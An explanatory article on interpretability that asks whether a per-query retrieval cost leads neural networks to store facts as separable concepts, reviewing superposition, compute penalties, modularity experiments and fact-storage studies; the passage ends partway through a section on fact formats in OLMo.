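# Does Query-Time Retrieval Cost Push Neural Networks Toward Separable Concepts?

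## What is retrieval cost, and what makes a concept separable?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In learning to do this well, it also learns facts, such as which city is the capital of which state. It stores these facts in its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than in a list. A fact's retrieval cost is the amount of computation the model needs to recover that fact from its parameters when answering a question.

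Engineers have good commercial reasons to keep retrieval cost low. Doing so might also push a network to keep its concepts separable, so that a person could find one, read it and change it without changing the others. This would help researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning and editing their parameters among the field's goals, and both are easier if concepts are separable. But "retrieval cost" has three common meanings and "separable" has four, and the same experiment can support the idea under one meaning and count against it under another.

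### One question, followed through a network

A model that has learned who owns Beats Music completes the sentence "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), produce such answers.

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, worked with a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose vectors have 1,536 entries. Each vector then goes through the layers in order. A layer is one repeated block of arithmetic, and its effect is to add something:

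vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Layers add to the vector and never overwrite it, so it is a running total, called the residual stream. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token, "by", into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Apple" scores highest.

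Most of the retrieval happens well before that. Geva and colleagues found that the early feed-forward layers add many associations at once to the vector at the subject's last token, here "Music". These layers can hardly be selective, because information flows only forward and at "Music" the model has not yet processed the words "is owned by". For the subject "Iron Man", GPT-2's vector at layer 40 decodes to tokens such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Information from the words that express the relation then moves to the final token. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the association that fits the relation from the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues observed this pattern in about 70% of predictions. To test the route, they blocked the final token's attention to the subject across a window of middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by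 up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%.

Beckmann's *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account of how a feed-forward layer holds a fact, using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". The layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix that responds strongly when "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present. A simple function then removes weak responses. A second matrix turns the remaining response into an addition to the residual stream that contains "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In the simplest case, a single weight links the person to the sport. The link is in the weights whatever the prompt is, and a prompt about Jordan only triggers it. Beckmann acknowledges that this account is simplified, because it gives every concept its own neuron and real networks mostly do not.

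### Features, superposition and probes

What real networks seem to have is features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. In the notation of Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, the network's state *h* is a sum over features:

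*h* = α₁*f*₁ + α₂*f*₂ + … + *b*

Here each *f* is a feature's direction, each α is how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the state and the feature's direction, which measures how far the state points along that direction.

This works perfectly if all the directions are at right angles. But a two-dimensional space has room for only two such directions, and a network often represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and a toy case with three features in two dimensions shows the drawback. Let "city" point along (1, 0), "musical instrument" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" along (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced like spokes of a wheel, and let *b* be zero.

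| Features present | State | Readings: city, instrument, tax | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| City and instrument | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the overlap produces false readings of −0.5 for the other two. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and so removes this error. With two features present, each registers at half its true strength. With all three present, all three readings are zero. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together, as cities, instruments and taxes rarely do within one token, and poorly when they often do.

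The toy case also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. If the two entries of the state are two neurons, the first neuron's activation changes whenever any of the three features is present. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Superposition is sufficient to make neurons polysemantic, but it is not necessary. For example, suppose the same space holds only two features, along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. So when Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean "less superposition", they are making a claim about directions, which does not settle whether individual neurons are monosemantic.

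To look for a concept in a real network, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts whether the concept is present. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it, because, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, probes pick up correlations and not causes. A probe can also fail even when the information is there. Kaplan trained something similar to a probe, a "readout" that translates the vector at an intermediate layer into a guess at the model's next token. Halfway up a 24-layer model, a readout trained on prose made acceptable guesses for 66% of tokens in prose and 17% in computer code. For a readout trained on prose, code and a third kind of text together, the figures were 64% and 61%. So the information about code was available at that layer, but the prose-trained readout often failed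 to extract it.

### Three ways to count the cost

The most literal measure of retrieval cost is the number of layers a fact must pass through in sequence. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured this for 2,000 prompts in each of two models. They took the vector at the subject (say, "Angela Merkel") after a given layer and copied it unchanged into all the layers above. If the model still gave her mother tongue correctly, the subject needed no further processing. On average, the subject needed 4.6 of the 32 layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 of the 36 in Qwen3 8B, though some facts took 15 or even 20. These figures cover only the processing of the subject, and the final token still needs later layers to pick out the answer.

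Even recognising a name takes a model several layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier research in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector at "Wales" decodes as a country in the United Kingdom after two layers, as a royal title after four, and as Diana herself only after six. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a model rebuilding a lookup table at run time.

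Depth is scarce because some questions require a model to retrieve one fact before it can look up another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It found an internal step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. For the two-step route to work, the model has to retrieve Texas early enough that later layers can find its capital. Attention makes the timing stricter because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, attention at layer 3 can use earlier tokens only as they are represented at layer 3. A fact that forms at layer 10 is therefore unavailable to the layers before it.

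Another measure of retrieval cost is the number of parameters used to process each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model splits its feed-forward layers into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Cheng and colleagues trained four models that differ in total size but all activate 3.8 billion parameters per token. Their dense model has 4.1 billion parameters in total, and their mixture-of-experts model has 26.7 billion. In the other two, they moved some of the capacity into a lookup memory, a large table from which the model reads a fixed number of entries per token. The table could grow from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters without changing the active count. When a model serves one person on a laptop, the active count is often the retrieval cost that the user notices because, as Kaplan explains, moving weights into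 the processor's fast memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

Finally, a model can leave a fact out of its weights and query an external store, such as a database or a collection of documents. Retrieval cost is then naturally measured in calls, each of which sends one query and returns one passage. A call also adds computation inside the model, because the layers must process the passage as extra tokens.

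### Capping a cost and charging for it

Ordinary pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, limits retrieval cost but does not directly penalize it. Every token runs through every layer. As Kaplan remarks, the word "the" in a stock phrase takes exactly as much computation as the last digit of a calculation. The training loss, which training minimizes, measures only how badly the model predicts. A model with 32 layers must therefore reach each fact within 32 layers, but it gets no direct reward for reaching it in 5 instead of 25. Reaching it sooner can help only indirectly, by freeing layers for other work.

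A designer who wants a real price has to write one into the loss. Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, did this with a gate in front of every layer except the first. For each token the gate takes a value *p* between 0 and 1 and scales the layer's addition to the residual stream by 1 − *p*, so that at *p* = 1 the layer contributes nothing. The loss becomes

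total loss = prediction loss + λ × (average of 1 − *p* over all tokens and gated layers)

and λ is the price of computation. On a corpus of Shakespeare, a price of 0.05 removed half of all token-layer operations and worsened the prediction loss by less than 0.5%. At 0.5 the model shut down almost entirely, with 3.6% of its gated computation left, and its loss rose by 5.9%.

At λ = 0, with no penalty on computation, the gates still removed 20% of the operations, apparently because some layers' additions were noise that made predictions worse. A network that skips layers is therefore not necessarily responding to a penalty. The models had only about five million parameters and predicted text one character at a time, so they provide little evidence about factual knowledge. Mohammed measured prediction quality and speed, but not how the models stored concepts. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) applies a similar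 idea to models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models run the same layers repeatedly and learn during pretraining when to stop processing each token. This saves about 10% of the computation at inference, and tokens that are hard to predict get more rounds.

Kaplan reduced computation after training by letting a token exit halfway through the network whenever the readout was confident enough. This left the models' weights unchanged, so it cannot have rearranged any concept. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96% of tokens could exit early on arithmetic word problems and 8% on explanations in Chinese. Early exit can also produce wrong answers. Three models that each solved sixty arithmetic problems when run in full solved between 10 and 28 of them with early exit.

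| Training regime | What it caps | What it charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | Number of layers; all parameters are active on every token | Nothing |
| Sparse experts | Active parameters per token, through the number of experts the router may pick | Nothing for computation; often a small penalty for using the experts unevenly |
| Lookup memory | Table entries read per token | Nothing |
| External store | Calls per question and length of the returned text | Nothing, unless the designer adds a price per call |
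| Explicit penalty on computation | Number of layers, as in a dense model | The average share of layers in use, multiplied by λ |

Four of the five regimes thus limit how much the network can retrieve. If "pressure" means penalizing the network for each retrieval during training, only the explicit-penalty regime fully applies it, and its experiments are the smallest of the five.

### Four meanings of "separable"

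A concept has its own place in a network if an identifiable part of the network stores it, such as one table entry, one expert, or a small group of weights. We can test this by removing that part and checking whether the network loses this concept and little else.

A concept has its own direction or neuron if one can read it from the activations without interference from other concepts. This criterion is about what the network computes while it runs, whereas a concept's place is where the weights store it. Requiring a separate neuron is stricter than requiring a separate direction, and Sharkey and colleagues report that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, since single neurons, like single attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), tend to respond to several kinds of feature.

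A concept is independently changeable if someone can alter it without affecting unrelated concepts. It is one recognisable idea if a person who looked at everything that activates it would give it a single name.

A concept can easily have one of these properties without the others. Imagine a network with a lookup memory that has learned about an invented country, Tarvia, whose capital is Melin and whose currency is the dorn. Whenever a text mentions Tarvia, the network reads entry 4,112 of its table and adds the contents to the residual stream, so Tarvia has its own place. Now the government moves to another city, and an engineer overwrites the entry with a vector for the new capital. This also erases the dorn, which was stored in the same entry, so the capital could not be changed alone. If the rule that assigns phrases to entries also sends "brass hinges" to 4,112, the entry no longer matches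 one recognisable idea either. Such collisions happen in real tables, and Cheng and colleagues limit the damage by using several assignment rules at once, together with a gate that mutes entries that do not fit the context.

Having its own direction does not make a feature independent either. In the toy case with cities, instruments and taxes, each feature has a distinct direction. When "city" and "instrument" are both present, both read 0.5. Deleting "city" by subtracting (1, 0) changes the state to (−0.5, 0.87) and raises the reading for "instrument" from 0.5 to 1, even though the edit was meant to remove only "city".

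In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, researchers could change a concept that had no single location. Lindsey and colleagues approximated the model's feed-forward layers with a dictionary of 30 million features and grouped by hand those that stood for Texas. When they suppressed that group and activated the features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas and left those for "say a capital" largely unchanged. Swapping Texas for California cleanly changed one recognisable idea, but the researchers had to assemble the group of features first. This is also a favourable case, since they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

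A group that is easy to name may have almost no effect on the model's answer. *ADAG* (2026) describes a method that labels groups automatically, and tests it on the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B by steering one group at a time. Steering the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with 93% probability. Steering "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at 53%, with "Oklahoma" at 22%. Steering "western state capitals" left "Austin" at 96.5%, although that label is as recognisable an idea as the other two.

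## Why might cheap retrieval separate concepts, and why might it not?

The argument that cheap retrieval should separate concepts starts from how many parts of a system need each concept. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) makes this argument for a future AI with general intelligence. Such an AI would have a world-model, or stock of knowledge about the world, that a planner and many learned rules of thumb would draw on. Nobody can tell in advance which facts a plan will need. In Ruthenis's example, the success of a social deception might depend on the weather on Mars. So the planner needs access to every concept, and many of the rules need access to some.

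A component must be able to decode a concept to use it. If each of 10,000 concepts had its own format, six components would need 60,000 decoders in total. A single shared format would reduce that to six. Ruthenis concludes that the concepts in a capable world-model will come to share a consistent format, and that researchers who work out this format could read the whole model at once instead of feature by feature.

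He also expects the knowledge to be in one place. An AI that plays chess and debates people as unrelated tasks can keep a separate model for each task. But if its opponent in both is the same person, a heated argument may distract them from the board, and their chess may reveal how they think. The AI then does better if what it learns in one task changes its expectations in the other.

Ruthenis's later *Research Agenda* (2025) introduces retrieval speed in a plan for building a world-model that people can read. He wants the model to be "well-structured", with a top-down hierarchy that lets a reader quickly find specific information. He argues that the shortest lossless description of the world would have this structure, because each bit of information would appear in only one variable. A fact that appears only once is easy to find and can be updated with a single change.

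This argument has gaps. Concepts can share a consistent format without being separable. In the toy case with cities, instruments and taxes, every feature has the same format, but the features still interfere. The compression argument is about storage, and the shortest description of something can be slow to consult, just as a compressed archive takes time to unpack. The agenda also describes a model that Ruthenis wants to build. He says only that similar structures might exist inside ordinary neural networks.

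Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from language models is mixed, since edits to a single fact often fail to spread to related ones. He suspects that researchers have not yet found the unified world-model, or that it becomes useful only at a higher level of capability. Those explanations make his idea hard to refute with any one model, though it implies that knowledge should become more unified as models improve. A commenter on the essay objects that an AI can divide up the same world in several ways, and could end up with multiple rough copies of one human concept. Ruthenis's own examples support this objection, since one can group people by country, profession or politics, and no amount of knowledge about nationalities yields the concept of a mathematician.

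### What the Gooder Regulator theorem leaves open

Ruthenis uses John Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem, from *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), to show that an AI needs a world-model. The theorem repairs an older result by Conant and Ashby, who had claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

A regulator is anything that chooses actions in order to control a system. In Wentworth's setup it first receives some data *x* about the system's state *S*. It keeps a summary *M*(*x*) and discards the rest. Later it receives more data, which in effect determines which of many games it has to play, and then it acts. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays every game optimally, that it keeps as little information as it can, and that the games are varied enough: whenever two sets of data imply different beliefs about *S*, at least one game has a different best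 strategy under each. Then, for any two possible sets of data *x* and *x′*,

*M*(*x*) = *M*(*x′*) exactly when *P*(*S* | *x*) = *P*(*S* | *x′*)

where *P*(*S* | *x*) is the probability distribution over states that a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing *x*.

The proof compares two sets of data. If they imply the same beliefs, the best strategy is the same for both, so a summary that distinguished them would contain useless information. If they imply different beliefs, some game requires a different strategy for each, so a player whose summary didn't distinguish them would lose that game. In Ruthenis's translation to machine learning, *x* is the training data, *M* is the network's parameters, and the later data is whatever situation the AI faces when it runs.

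So the theorem determines what information the summary must hold, but Wentworth points out that it leaves open how to arrange that information. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* finds that the simpler theorems in the same family imply nothing about structure.

An example with two facts shows how much freedom remains. Let A be whether a bridge is open and B whether a ferry is running. Suppose a system can store bits and read them one at a time.

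| What the system stores | Reads to answer "A?" | Reads to answer "B?" | Reads to answer "Do A and B differ?" | Bits to rewrite when only A changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A; whether A and B differ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A; B; whether A and B differ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three arrangements satisfy the theorem. The last one does because its redundant third bit takes up space but adds no information. In the second arrangement, the ferry has no bit of its own, and an engineer who flips the first bit to close the bridge also changes the answer about the ferry.

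Penalizing reads can favour one arrangement over another even when the two are equal under the theorem. If people ask only about the bridge and the ferry, equally often, the first arrangement needs one read per question and the second needs 1.5 on average. The penalty then favours storing the facts separately, as the hypothesis predicts. But if people often ask all three questions, the redundant arrangement is the fastest, although a change to the bridge means rewriting two bits. Penalizing reads therefore separates the answers to common questions, which may not be the underlying concepts.

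### Modules from a cost on connections

The best experimental support for the hypothesis comes from evolved networks. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) gave small networks an artificial retina of eight pixels. Each network had to detect whether the left and right halves each contained a target pattern. A network can do this by classifying each half separately and then combining the two results, but the task doesn't require this approach.

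The networks had at most 23 nodes and learned by simulated evolution, not gradient descent. In each of 50 runs, a population of 1,000 networks mutated and reproduced for 25,000 generations. In one condition, the more accurate networks had more offspring. In the other, selection also favoured networks with short connections, measured by the sum of their squared lengths, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

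Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a standard score called *Q*. It takes the best division of a network into modules and compares the number of connections inside the modules with the number expected in a random network of the same size.

| Result | Selection for accuracy alone | Accuracy and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
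| Runs with the left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt when the question changes from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Accuracy alone does not produce modules, because non-modular networks can also be perfectly accurate. A search for good networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity found perfectly accurate ones throughout, but those with the lowest connection cost were modular. Selection for lower connection cost was essential, since making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), a follow-up paper, found that a connection cost also led networks to form modules made of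 smaller modules.

Clune and colleagues also tried a control task with no natural parts, in which networks had to answer whether any four pixels were on. The connection cost raised modularity there too, though by less. This weakens the link to concepts, because a cluster in the wiring doesn't always correspond to a part of the problem.

Modules can also arise when goals change. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) used a similar retina and switched the question between "both" and "either". The judgement about each half stays useful, and only the final step of combining the two judgements changes. Their networks developed a module for each side, while networks with a fixed goal remained tangled. In the 2013 experiments, a connection cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and combining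 the two produced more than either alone. However, changing goals may not reliably produce modules. A later attempt to reproduce the 2005 result for neural networks, with a simpler selection rule, found tangled networks under both fixed and alternating goals.

Both pressures differ from a retrieval cost. Changing goals favor networks that are easy to modify. A connection cost applies once to the whole network, regardless of which connections a query uses, while a retrieval cost applies at every query and only to what that query uses. This difference matters most for duplicates. Storing a fact six times takes more connections than storing it once, so a connection cost discourages it, but a retrieval cost does not and may encourage it.

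### One store or six copies

Suppose a network has to learn a million facts. Each takes 30 bits, enough to pick one answer out of about a billion. Questions about each fact come in six formats: a plain question, a sentence to complete, a multiple-choice item, a true-or-false statement, a line of code and a question in French.

The network could keep one shared store of facts. It would then answer in two steps, first translating the question into the store's standard form and then looking up the fact. Or it could keep a separate copy of the facts for each format and answer in one step.

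| Design | Storage | Steps per query |
|---|---|---|
| One shared store | 30 million bits | 2 |
| Six separate copies | 180 million bits | 1 |

Let *s* be the price of storing one bit, *c* the price of one step, and *n* the number of queries over the network's lifetime. The total costs are

shared store: 30,000,000 *s* + 2*cn*

separate copies: 180,000,000 *s* + *cn*

and the copies are cheaper when *cn* > 150,000,000 *s*. If a step costs as much as storing a bit, that happens after 150 million queries, or 150 per fact. If a step costs ten times as much, it happens after 15 per fact. With *N* facts of *b* bits, *k* formats and one step saved per query, the condition is

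*cn* > *sNb*(*k* − 1)

Raising *c*, the retrieval cost per query, makes this condition easier to satisfy, so in this model it pushes the network away from storing each fact in one place.

A network can keep the shared store and still add a copy of one fact for one format, which uses 30*s* and saves *c* each time somebody asks for that fact in that format. If *c* = *s*, the copy saves as much as it uses after 30 such queries. The network would then have several extra copies of a fact people often ask for, such as a capital city, but none of a minor poet's birthplace. Ruthenis describes much the same tradeoff when he notes that people rely on instincts and cached computations, which correspond to the copies here, because reasoning everything out is slower.

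Limited storage restricts copying. If the network has room for only 100 million bits, six full copies do not fit, however much computation a query takes. It can keep the shared store and use the other 70 million bits for about 2.3 million shortcuts, out of six million combinations of fact and format. Training data limits copying too, since a network cannot learn a French shortcut for a fact that never appears in French in its training data. A shared store is also easier to update, because changing a fact in six copies takes six edits, but ordinary pretraining does not penalise a network for edits that somebody may want to make later.

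The balance between *s* and *c* therefore matters more than either alone, and some efficient designs shift it toward copying. A mixture-of-experts model or a lookup memory limits the computation per token while letting total storage grow. When storage is plentiful relative to computation, there is little pressure to avoid duplicates.

A transformer may also have to duplicate facts because its layers run in order. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) considers the question "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" An efficient program would store everyone's relationships in one table and look up two entries. For 1,000 people and ten kinds of relationship, the table needs about 100,000 bits. But by the time a transformer has found Bob's boss, the layers that hold the table may already have run, and it can't return to them. It may need a second copy of the table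 in later layers, which doubles the storage.

If layer order is the obstacle, letting the network reuse its layers should help, and it does. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) made the lower four layers of a model share parameters with the upper four, and the model generalised well on two-step questions. But a network that can reuse its stored facts does not always do so. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) examined looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly. In some of them, the first step used a different computation from the one that answers simple questions, so the second step could not reuse it and needed its own copy of each fact. The models were trained on only two or four two-step sentences per simple fact, and a looped model can learn to generalise when trained on many more.

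### Packing unrelated concepts together

Pressure to reduce retrieval compute could lead a network to store many concepts in one place, as well as to copy one concept to many places. Narrower vectors take less compute to process. Reading a feature from a vector with 1,000 entries takes a tenth of the multiplications needed for one with 10,000. The saving within a layer is larger, since the size of its matrices usually grows with the square of the vector's width. Pressure to use fewer active parameters could therefore favor fitting the same features into fewer dimensions, depending on how much harm the overlap does.

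In the toy case, "city" and "musical instrument" interfere only when both are present, and the readout for each is then 0.5 instead of 1. The squared error is 0.25 for each feature and 0.5 for the pair, so the expected error per token is 0.5 times the probability that both are present.

| Pair of features | How often each occurs | How often both occur | Error from overlap, per million tokens | Error from leaving one feature out, per million tokens |
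|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and unrelated | 1 token in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Rare and related | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 167 | 1,000 |
| Common and unrelated | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

Overlapping two rare, unrelated features causes only a two-thousandth of the error that the network would make by ignoring one of them. If the two features turn up together in a third of their occurrences, overlapping them causes over 300 times as much error as overlapping unrelated ones. A network that minimises this error should therefore overlap "musical instrument" with "tax" rather than with "concert". This makes it less likely that each part of an efficient network will match one recognisable idea, because the concepts that can share space with the least error are unrelated.

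*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. The table supports this for frequent features. For safety-critical features, it depends on the training loss. A concept such as deception could matter greatly to people but be rare in text, in which case ordinary training would put no special pressure on the network to keep its direction clean.

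The calculation treats every overlap as harmful, which is not always right. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text, and found that interference could help when features were correlated. If "strings" often appears with "guitar", a faint reading of "strings" caused by "guitar" will often be correct. The networks arranged features according to which ones were active together, so related features shared space. A region of such a network could well have a recognisable theme, but its features would still be hard to change one at a time because each one's reading partly depends on its neighbours.

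### Experiments that come close

A brief search found no published experiment that varies a penalty on computation per query and measures how modular the network becomes, but it could easily have missed one. Mohammed attaches a penalty to the gates but does not measure concepts. *Learning When to Think* (2026) penalises an agent's internal computation steps in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and discusses the effect on latency and energy. *RouterInterp* (2026), a study of routing in mixture-of-experts models, notes that little work has been done on interpreting models with adaptive computation.

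In the closest test, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to draw pictures such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They varied the number of layers by up to three in either direction. They then changed each weight slightly in turn and used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. A network's score was the share of weights for which it did. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly on both sides. If forcing a network to answer in fewer steps always made it better organised, the shallowest networks should have scored highest. However, the experiment fixed the number of steps instead of penalising each step, and a drawing that survives small changes to the network's weights is only indirect evidence of separate concepts.

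In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) gave a network's 128 hidden neurons positions on a plane and made signals between them take time proportional to the distance. Gradient descent adjusted both the connection weights and the positions while the network learned to recognise spoken digits. Without an added penalty, the networks came to rely mainly on short connections, and neurons with similar inputs gathered in the same area. But modularity rose steadily only when the researchers penalised longer connections more heavily. The delays also didn't penalise slow answers, and a network could use a long delay to hold information for later. So this is mostly further evidence that penalising connections encourages modularity, this time with gradient descent.

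*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied such a penalty, called a connection cost, to agents trained by reinforcement learning. By the time modules emerged, the networks had lost about 90% or more of their parameters, and the agents' average returns had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in two environments and by 0.8% in a third. A developer who wanted modules for safety might accept a loss of 0.8%, but 12% would be hard to justify in a commercial model. The pressure may also need to be severe, since *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* suggests that different parts of a network may take on different functions only when the connections between them are extremely narrow.

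A penalty on neural activity is closer to a penalty on each query, because it applies every time the network processes an input. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) trained networks to report what an object was and where it was. Without constraints, each neuron responded to a mixture of the two. When the researchers required activity to be non-negative and penalised large activities and weights, the neurons split into a "what" group and a "where" group. This gives the hypothesis some support, but the networks had only two variables to separate and no large body of facts to store, so there was little need for copying or packing.

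### What each account predicts

The shared-store, copying and packing accounts disagree about results that researchers can measure.

| Test | Shared store | Copying | Packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a fact using one question format | The answer changes in every format | The answer changes mainly in that format | Answers about unrelated facts change too |
| Remove the part that stores a fact | The model loses the fact in every format | The model loses it in one format | The model loses it together with unrelated facts |
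| Teach a new fact in one format | The model can use it in the others | The model often fails in the others | No clear prediction |
| Compare famous and obscure facts | Both have one place | Famous facts have more places | Rare features overlap more |
| Raise the price per query | Concepts become more separate | Copies multiply, starting with the most requested facts | More features share each dimension |
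| Add storage without adding active computation | Little change | More copies | Less overlap, if the new storage gives features more room |

Copying and packing can occur together, since a network might store six copies of a fact and pack each one in with unrelated material. But they damage separability in different ways. If a network only copied, every copy could have its own direction and match one recognisable idea, so its features would look tidy to a researcher. The problem would show up only when an edit to one copy left the other five unchanged. If a network only packed, each fact could be stored in a single place, but reading or changing it would disturb its neighbours.

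The most direct test would train the same model on the same facts with several different penalties on retrieval per query, keeping total storage fixed, and count for each fact how many places in the network researchers must change before the model gives the new answer in every format. As the penalty increases, the count should fall toward one if Ruthenis is right about access. If the copying argument is right, the count should rise, and fastest for the facts that people ask about most. If a shared store appears, repeating the experiment with more storage would show whether the retrieval penalty produced it or the network only lacked room for copies.

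## Does an ordinary language model keep each fact in one place?

Dense models show how a network stores facts when no one has tried to make retrieval more efficient. For several years, the evidence suggested that these models store each fact in one place, somewhere in their middle layers.

### Keys, values and causal tracing

In 2021 Mor Geva and three co-authors proposed that a feed-forward layer works as a key-value memory. Each neuron has one key and one value. In Beckmann's example about Michael Jordan, the key is the pattern that detects his name, and the value is the addition about basketball. For an incoming vector *x*,

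layer output = sum over neurons of max(0, *key* · *x*) × *value*

so the better the match, the more of its value a neuron adds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, describe this as a common hypothesis about where models hold facts. If one key matched only requests for the capital of France, and its value pointed toward "Paris", the fact would have an address, like a row in a database.

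Causal tracing seemed to offer a way to find where a model stores a fact. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher runs both prompts and saves all the internal vectors. She then reruns the France prompt but replaces one vector, say the one at "France" after layer 5, with its counterpart from the Italy run. If the answer changes to "Rome", that vector contained the information about which country was named. The share of prompts on which the answer changes, from 0 to 1, measures how much that site matters. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses this version, while earlier researchers scrambled the subject with random noise. According to Zhang and colleagues, tracing pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, and an editing method called ROME then changed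 individual facts by adjusting the weights there.

But a trace of "The capital of France is" shows only which vectors matter for that sentence. A multiple-choice question about the same capital might depend on different weights. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) is the most direct test of this possibility.

### When the same fact appears in different formats

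Elhelo and colleagues took 230 facts from five relations, such as a country's capital or a company's headquarters. They asked OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public intermediate versions, about each fact at 105 points in its training, using six formats with ten wordings per format.

If every format drew on one store, a fact that the model could retrieve in one format should be available in every other format that the model had learned to handle. In symbols,

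*E*(fact, format) ≤ max(*E*(fact, any other format), *E*(format))

where *E* is the point in training at which something first works. For example, the model became competent at multiple-choice questions at step 99,000. If it first filled in "Paris" in a sentence with a blank at step 200,000, it should also have picked Paris from a list by step 200,000.

The model retrieved the fact late or never in 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format that could test this prediction. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figure was 50.3%. Elhelo and colleagues counted a fact as retrieved when the model gave the right answer an average probability above 0.6, after correcting for guessing. Moving that threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 hardly changed the result for the smaller model, but at 0.8 the larger model's figure fell to 33.5%.

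| Format | Example | Facts that arrived on time | Entanglement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | 31.9% | Not tested |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | 47.4% | 0.13 |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | 49.7% | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four cities | 72.3% | 0.15 |
| Negative multiple choice | What is NOT the capital city of France? | 41.9% | 0.24 |
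| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | 65.3% | 0.25 |

(The entanglement score comes from the masking study below. A low score means that researchers could remove a fact from that format cleanly.)

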